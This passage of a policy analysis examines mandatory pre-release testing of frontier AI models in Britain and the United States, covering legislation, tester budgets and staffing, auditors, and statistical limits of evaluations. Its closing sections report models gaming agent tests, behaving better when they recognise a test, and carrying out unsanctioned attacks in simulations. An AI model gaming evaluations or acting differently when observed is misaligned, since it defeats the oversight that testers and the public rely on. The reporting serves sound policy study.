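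### The cybersecurity clause

The government has meanwhile sought some power over AI developers through another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates rules for organisations that run essential services such as energy, health, transport and drinking water. In a debate on the bill recorded by Westminster Brief, a government speaker called the existing rules a targeted measure and said "we regulate only where we must". Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill already applied to companies that provide the relevant services in Britain, wherever they are established.

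On October 19, 2026, ministers tabled an amendment about AI. Its official purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation, after consulting industry. A week earlier, Narayan had told Parliament that he wanted to find ways to identify and report near misses, reduce risks that AI spreads across organisations, and share lessons from incidents.

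Smith reads the clause much more broadly. In her view, it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and sanction those that refused. The bill could cover a foreign developer as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre used its model, or downloaded the model's weights and built something on it.

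The government's description and Smith's can both be accurate, because a clause of this kind gives ministers a wide power and lets them decide how much of it to use. Suppose a British electricity company uses Kestrel to manage its network. Ministers could write regulations requiring Alder to report serious faults, which would fit the official purpose. They could also go further and require Alder to test Kestrel for hacking skills. Members of Parliament would vote on those regulations but normally could not amend them.

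The clause could therefore lead to compulsory tests, but it doesn't set any itself. It leaves open who would do the testing, when, with what access, and what would follow a bad result. Its reach also depends on essential services, so it would probably affect Alder only when an organisation such as the electricity company started to rely on Kestrel, which would usually be on the market by then. A chatbot that helped a criminal design a weapon might never be covered if no power station or hospital used it.

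Smith also objects that ministers introduced the clause at the last stage where Parliament could make substantive changes, leaving very little time to examine it. Supporters of testing have as much reason to be annoyed as opponents, because regulations that ministers write without much debate could be either intrusive or too mild to achieve anything.

The clause is also hard to reconcile with what Reynolds said in December. If the government can impose duties on foreign developers whose models support the electricity grid, it can't also claim that it is unable to regulate foreign developers. It could defend treating grid suppliers differently on grounds of cost, because a company that wants to supply the grid expects strict rules, while one that sells a general chatbot may not.

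Backbenchers proposed more drastic powers. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, by the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, would allow regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers made a similar call for a "kill switch" in September. Such powers would help during an attack, but they would not let ministers find out what Kestrel could do before Alder released it, or switch off copies in other countries.

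### The Lords bill

Any member of either house can propose a law, but the government controls most of the timetable, so private members' bills rarely pass without its help. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. The Lords passed it the following May, but it had no time to get through the Commons before the general election. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025.

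The bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and find gaps in their responsibilities. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have to let independent auditors accredited by the authority examine their processes and systems. As written, the bill would cover more businesses than the Illinois law, which applies only to large frontier developers.

A bill that covers every business using AI is a poor design for a frontier testing law. Taken literally, it could require an audit of a hairdresser who answers customers' emails with a chatbot, yet it has little detail on how to test Kestrel for hacking skills. Ministers would have to set out most of the duties in regulations. The bill has been more useful for getting the government to explain its delays in public than it would be for finding dangerous models.

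### The G20 plan

Burnham wants to pursue common safeguards through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. Britain takes over the presidency from the United States for 2027. According to Business Quarter, the government plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification, but could still introduce its own protections before the talks finish. Byrne's committee wants a global convention on AI safety in 2027 and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one.

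A common test would answer most of Reynolds's objection, since a company could not avoid it by staying out of Britain. But the G20 works by consensus and can't make law. Trump rejected global AI regulation in November, and either he or Xi could reduce the compact to a general statement. A convention would bind the countries that ratified it, but ratification takes time, and those countries would then have to pass their own laws to apply it to companies.

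In September 2024 the United Kingdom signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not require anyone to test a frontier model before release. It also gives governments a good deal of freedom in how they apply it to private companies.

A smaller group might achieve more. Together, Britain, the EU, Japan and Canada make up about a quarter of the world economy. If Anthropic's sales followed the same pattern, a 30-day delay in all four would defer about $140 million in the earlier example, compared with $17 million for Britain alone:

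$0.57 billion × 0.25 ≈ $0.14 billion

A company facing that cost would have more reason to let testers see a model before its American launch, so that it could release the model everywhere at once. The four could also accept each other's results, so that the company would not have to take the same test four times.

Parliament could legislate before other countries do by passing a testing duty that takes effect only when the EU or the United States agrees to recognise British test results, or when enough other countries adopt a similar duty. Companies would have little reason to withhold models in the meantime, and Burnham would have a finished law to show the other G20 governments.

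## Do governments have the means to run the tests?

The American government could not run a mandatory testing scheme with its present staff, and Britain could probably run only a small one. Testing 32 major releases a year would cost roughly $17 million, a little more than CAISI's 2026 budget. Finding that money would be easier than recruiting experts, protecting them from political pressure and producing results reliable enough to justify blocking a model.

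### What a scheme needs

Under voluntary agreements, a government can test only the models it has time for. A mandatory scheme has to deal with every model the law covers, including those whose developers do not want to cooperate, and its decisions have to hold up if challenged. The table lists what officials would need to test Kestrel, the fictional model from Alder.

| Need | Purpose |
|---|---|
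| Skilled staff | Design the tests, get the best performance out of Kestrel and interpret the results |
| Computing power | Run the network attack many times |
| Secure facilities | Stop thieves from copying Kestrel, and stop Kestrel from reaching real networks |
| Deep access | Study a version without safeguards, its written reasoning and how Alder trained it |
| Classified expertise | Judge whether its advice about a weapon would work |
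| Legal staff | Write orders, protect trade secrets and defend decisions in court |
| An appeal process | Let Alder challenge a result before somebody neutral |

CAISI and AISI have at least some of the first five. Neither can order a company to do anything, so they have had little need for an appeal process, and a government would have to build one almost from scratch.

The need for secure facilities has become more urgent since the break-in at Hugging Face. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report about unsanctioned agent behaviour during one of its routine hacking tests, and on October 1 it described security changes to its test environment and the work that remained. If a government forced Alder to hand over Kestrel without safeguards and then let it escape, the scheme might not last long.

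Access is also incomplete. AISI's researchers do not learn how the top models are trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Without that information, they may not know whether Alder trained Kestrel on questions similar to those in their test.

### Money and people

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million.

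The gap may widen. In October the British government said it would invest another £120 million ($161 million) in AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

| | CAISI | AISI | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $15 million in 2026, including the loan | About $80 million to $90 million a year | Anthropic: $17 billion in revenue in one quarter |
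| Staff | Perhaps 30 technical staff | More than 100 technical staff | OpenAI: about 4,000 employees in late 2025 |
| Pay | About $195,000 at the top of the standard federal scale | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders | OpenAI: stock awards averaging about $1.5 million per employee |

The figure of 30 is an estimate that assumes Transformer's ratio also holds for technical staff. The Wall Street Journal reported the OpenAI figures in December 2025.

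AISI already makes exceptions to the usual pay rules. Its job advert *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, reposted by IT Jobs Watch, offers a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of up to £76,230, so the allowance can make up more than half of the total. The job also requires a security clearance, which normally requires at least two years' residence in Britain and so rules out many foreign researchers.

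Low pay has not stopped AISI from hiring good people. The Star reports that many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages. But they may have joined for interesting research and early access to new models, and a mandatory scheme would also need people willing to repeat the same checks on many releases a year.

American politicians broadly agree that CAISI needs more money. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reports. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration has requested $27 million for the 2027 budget year. A House bill would authorise only $20 million because a procedural rule stopped its supporters from asking for more.

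The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which in May 2026 put the annual cost of a limited CAISI at $26 million and a fully equipped one at $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The institute wants a larger CAISI, so it has little reason to underestimate the cost. But the estimate covers the centre's existing duties, which do not include compulsory tests, court cases or appeals.

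### Turnover and political pressure

CAISI also lacks stable leadership, which more money would not fix. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

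In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. That month Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to ask about reports of the ban (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). But NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so either CAISI finished it before the ban or the ban has exceptions.

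In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some critics worry that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

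A centre with the president's attention might finally get $84 million, but Alder would have good reason to wonder whether its test result depended on its politics. That doubt matters more if the result can keep Kestrel off the market.

The pressure on AISI has come partly from abroad. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI regained access after 17 days but concludes that the institute can no longer take such access for granted.

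AISI has also been slow to respond to Parliament. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director that MPs had waited almost two months for a reply to a request to meet. The reply proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. Parliament might tolerate this from a research body, but it would not from one with power over companies.

### How many testers would a law need?

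Suppose a law covers 32 major releases a year and each test takes 12 people 22 working days, about the length of the 30-day review in Trump's June order. At 220 working days per person per year, the testing takes about 38 person-years:

32 × 12 × 22 ÷ 220 ≈ 38

These inputs are assumptions. A narrow hacking test might need four people for a week, while a thorough study of a model's behaviour could need 12 for months. The total also rises quickly if the law covers more than first releases.

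| What the law covers | Assumption | Person-years added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public releases | 32 models, 22 days each | 38 | 38 |
| Retests | Half the models need another 11 days | 10 | 48 |
| Internal models | One more model for each public release, 22 days each | 38 | 86 |
| Updates | Four updates to each public model, 5.5 days each | 38 | 125 |

If CAISI has about 30 technical staff, they could not manage even the first row. AISI could manage the first two rows, but they would occupy almost half of a technical staff of 100. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset.

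Someone also has to build the tests. The Institute for Progress budgets $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring AI progress. It expects tests to last many years before they need major updates. That looks optimistic for hacking tests, where two OpenAI tools recently beat AISI's hardest test in five hours.

The cost is still small by the industry's standards. The institute assumes that each specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. With its allowances for other overheads, contractors and computing, 38 person-years would cost about $17 million and 125 about $57 million. The smaller sum is about $0.5 million per release, roughly a thousandth of what a 30-day delay would defer in the earlier Anthropic example.

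Some months would also be busier than the average. A staff of 38 can run three tests at once. If six companies finish models in the same month, three of them have to wait until the next month, or the government has to employ 72 testers, many of whom would be idle in a quiet month. OpenAI's blueprint lets a company release its model if CAISI is late, so the three companies that waited might never have their models tested.

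AI tools can help by writing test software and searching long records of what a model did. If they cut each team from 12 people to six, every figure in the table halves. But a tester that uses one model to examine another has to check that the first doesn't miss the same things as the second.

### Should the tester also enforce?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposed a law to make AISI an independent body, but not a regulator. The institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, wrote the paper with people from industry, universities and campaign groups. It argued that enforcement would threaten AISI's position as a trusted technical body. The concern is reasonable, since Alder's engineers would probably be less open with a tester that could fine the company.

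ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. It argues that promises remain voluntary until somebody can enforce them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also found that goodwill does not guarantee AISI access to models before release.

The 17-day interruption in September weakens the Tony Blair Institute's argument. AISI had been a trusted tester without regulatory powers for almost three years, and it still lost access at the White House's request. But a right to access under British law might not have helped much. Alder would have had to choose between breaking that law and annoying the American government, and since it is based in San Francisco, it might well have broken the law.

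The power to demand access can be separate from the power to punish. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules and fines airlines. Similarly, a law could give AISI a right to test Kestrel and let another body decide how to respond to the result. The Tony Blair Institute cites a similar British arrangement for health data, in which one office gives guidance and another enforces the law.

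This would only partly preserve trust, because Alder would know that its results were going to a regulator. The law could let AISI keep informal conversations private and pass on only test results and evidence of serious danger. A separate regulator would also need some technical staff of its own to judge whether Alder's objections to a result had merit.

The department that houses the testing body also matters. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Congress did something similar in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission after years of complaints that the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

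### Private auditors

A government could license private firms to do most of the testing. The draft Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license these firms. According to Transformer, large developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor but could have ignored its recommendations. In the example, repeating one test in ten to check the auditors' work would take CAISI about four person-years, compared with 38 for doing all the testing itself.

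Private firms can pay more than a government and hire faster, but they are less likely to have the classified knowledge needed for weapons tests, so officials would probably have to run those tests themselves.

Few firms could run the tests now. METR and Apollo Research have tested frontier models before release, but they are small, and several developers could easily want them in the same week. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite figures of 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the business of checking AI systems in Britain, known as AI assurance. Those figures cover all kinds of AI, and someone who checks recruitment software for bias may know nothing about attacking a corporate network.

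Market forecasts are also a poor guide to testing capacity. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) predicted that the world market for technologies that make AI safer or check it, including security and authentication products, would reach $276 billion by 2030. It said most of these technologies still needed research and development before they could operate at scale.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help define what an auditor must be able to do, and the UK Accreditation Service to certify firms that meet those requirements. New firms could also use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which several other governments' institutes already use. This would lower costs and make results easier to compare. But if every auditor used the same software and similar tests, they could all miss the same danger.

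AI developers usually pay their own auditors, so an auditor that fails a developer's model may lose a customer. Rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to assess mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Assigning auditors at random, as Anthropic suggests, would help. So would a levy that developers pay to a public body, which then hires the auditor.

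There are good precedents for charging developers a levy to fund testing. American drug companies pay more than $4 million to have regulators review a major application, and the Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of AI testing. A frontier developer could easily afford a levy of $0.5 million per model, so cost is a weak reason to let Alder choose its own examiner.

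### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows both why governments delegate tests and how delegation can fail. A new type of airliner needs the FAA's approval before it can carry passengers, but the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in the unit that did the delegated work.

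The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had software called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The company admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training requirements group about this change. Pilots' manuals did not explain the software.

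False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Much of this could happen with AI. Alder might submit Kestrel for testing in March and give it better hacking tools in April, much as Boeing strengthened MCAS after the system's early safety assessment. The testers' report would then be accurate only for the earlier version. A law would have to make Alder report such changes, which is why the updates in the table above are worth the 38 person-years they take.

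The people who checked Boeing's work were Boeing employees. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure in their work. An outside auditor would be more independent, though perhaps not by much if Alder were its biggest client.

After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but passed a law in 2020 that gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees could act for it. The law also required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. This was a sensible compromise for an industry with a very good overall safety record.

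AI regulators would start from a weaker position than the FAA, which had detailed standards, decades of crash investigations and several years to examine the 737 MAX. An AI tester might have a month, and experts still disagree about what some of the tests measure.

### Why tests can miss things

A test shows what a model did under certain conditions, and the model may be able to do much more. Better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts can raise the score.

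Suppose Kestrel succeeds in the network attack 5% of the time. If AISI runs ten attempts, there is a 60% chance that all of them fail:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

A criminal who makes 100 attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. More test attempts make the estimate more reliable but use more computing power. AISI has released optstop, a tool that directs computing power to where results are still uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise enough.

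Scores can also be too high. CAISI has studied how models cheat in tests of AI agents. A model that finds the answer to a hacking exercise online, for example, gets full marks without showing any hacking skill. The Institute for Progress points out that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved the problem properly or failed because the question was flawed.

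A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Test environments often look artificial, with invented companies and implausibly convenient opportunities to misbehave, and training data includes a great deal of writing about AI testing, so a model may be able to recognise a test. It may then behave better without any intention to deceive, if training rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that looked like tests.

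The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The same month, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The model's output mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo expected to learn little without new experiments, which would have taken too long.

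A model's ability to recognise tests affects some results more than others. It is hard to complete a 32-step network attack by accident, so success is good evidence of skill even if the model recognises the test. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence still that it will behave well elsewhere. In September, AISI found that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach their victims through software they already trust. The result is worrying, but it cannot show how often the model would do this outside a simulation.

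### Why thresholds are disputed

Even with a perfect measurement, people could still disagree about how much skill is too much. A hospital might find it intolerable that a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into networks, while a security company might want to buy that model.

For some dangers there is no agreed measurement either. When Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate its research, the model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer informative. The company relied partly on a survey of 16 of its employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. It is sensible to ask people who use a model every day, but a court would give little weight to a government survey of 16 of its own officials.

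The June dispute over Fable was also about thresholds. Officials and Anthropic disagreed mostly about whether the behavior the Amazon researchers had elicited from the model was dangerous enough to matter.

### Could a test result stand up in court?

American federal judges decide whether to admit scientific evidence partly by asking whether others can check the method, how often it is wrong and whether experts accept it. AISI's network attack test would do fairly well on the first criterion, because another laboratory could repeat it. Tests for loss of control would probably do worse on all three criteria.

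An agency that blocked a model would usually have to show that its decision was reasonable and based on the evidence it had, which is easier than proving that Kestrel is dangerous. If the tests were secret, Alder could hardly challenge questions it had never seen. A judge could examine them privately or let lawyers with security clearances do so, but this would add to the legal staff a scheme needs.

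False alarms would be a serious problem if one test could trigger a ban. Suppose two of the year's 32 models are truly dangerous. A test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 3 safe ones:

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 3) ≈ 38%

A flagged model is more likely to be safe than dangerous, even though the test is right nine times out of ten. If a second test with the same error rates also flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 84%. The second test helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so running the same test again would add very little.

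A single result could therefore justify requiring Alder to publish the finding, answer questions or submit to a second test. It might also justify a short delay if the possible harm were extreme. A long ban should require stronger evidence from more than one kind of test.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Opponents of mandatory testing use these weaknesses to argue for waiting. They say a law that relies on immature tests could needlessly delay useful models and give the public false confidence in models that pass. The trade groups that opposed the Illinois audit made a similar argument.

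But a government that waits for settled science before hiring testers may have nobody to check new systems when the risks grow. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute judged that existing frontier systems posed limited risks to cybersecurity and national security, so restrictive rules were not justified on those grounds. That was fair at the time, but less than two years later Mythos could complete AISI's whole network attack.

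Supporters argue instead that if nobody can tell whether Kestrel is safe, Alder should have to provide the evidence, because it built the model, knows it best and profits from it. Britain introduced a similar requirement for offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators now have to submit a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that they have controlled the main dangers, and a regulator has to accept it before they can operate.

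A safety case would save the government some work, since reading Alder's evidence takes fewer people than producing it. But the evidence would be no better, because Alder can't prove that Kestrel lacks a dangerous skill any more than AISI can. Engineers who assess an oil platform have an advantage here, because they know how gas explodes. A strict regulator could reject every AI safety case, which would effectively ban new frontier models even though legislators had never voted for a ban.

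The rule for unclear results may therefore matter as much as the test. If a fifth of the 32 releases produce unclear results, about six models a year depend on that rule. All six go on sale if the government has to prove danger, and none do if the developer has to prove safety. A law could avoid both extremes by treating closed and open models differently. Alder could offer a closed version of Kestrel to a limited group of customers, with close monitoring, while testing continued. It would have to wait before publishing Kestrel's weights, because it could not take them back if the next test went badly.
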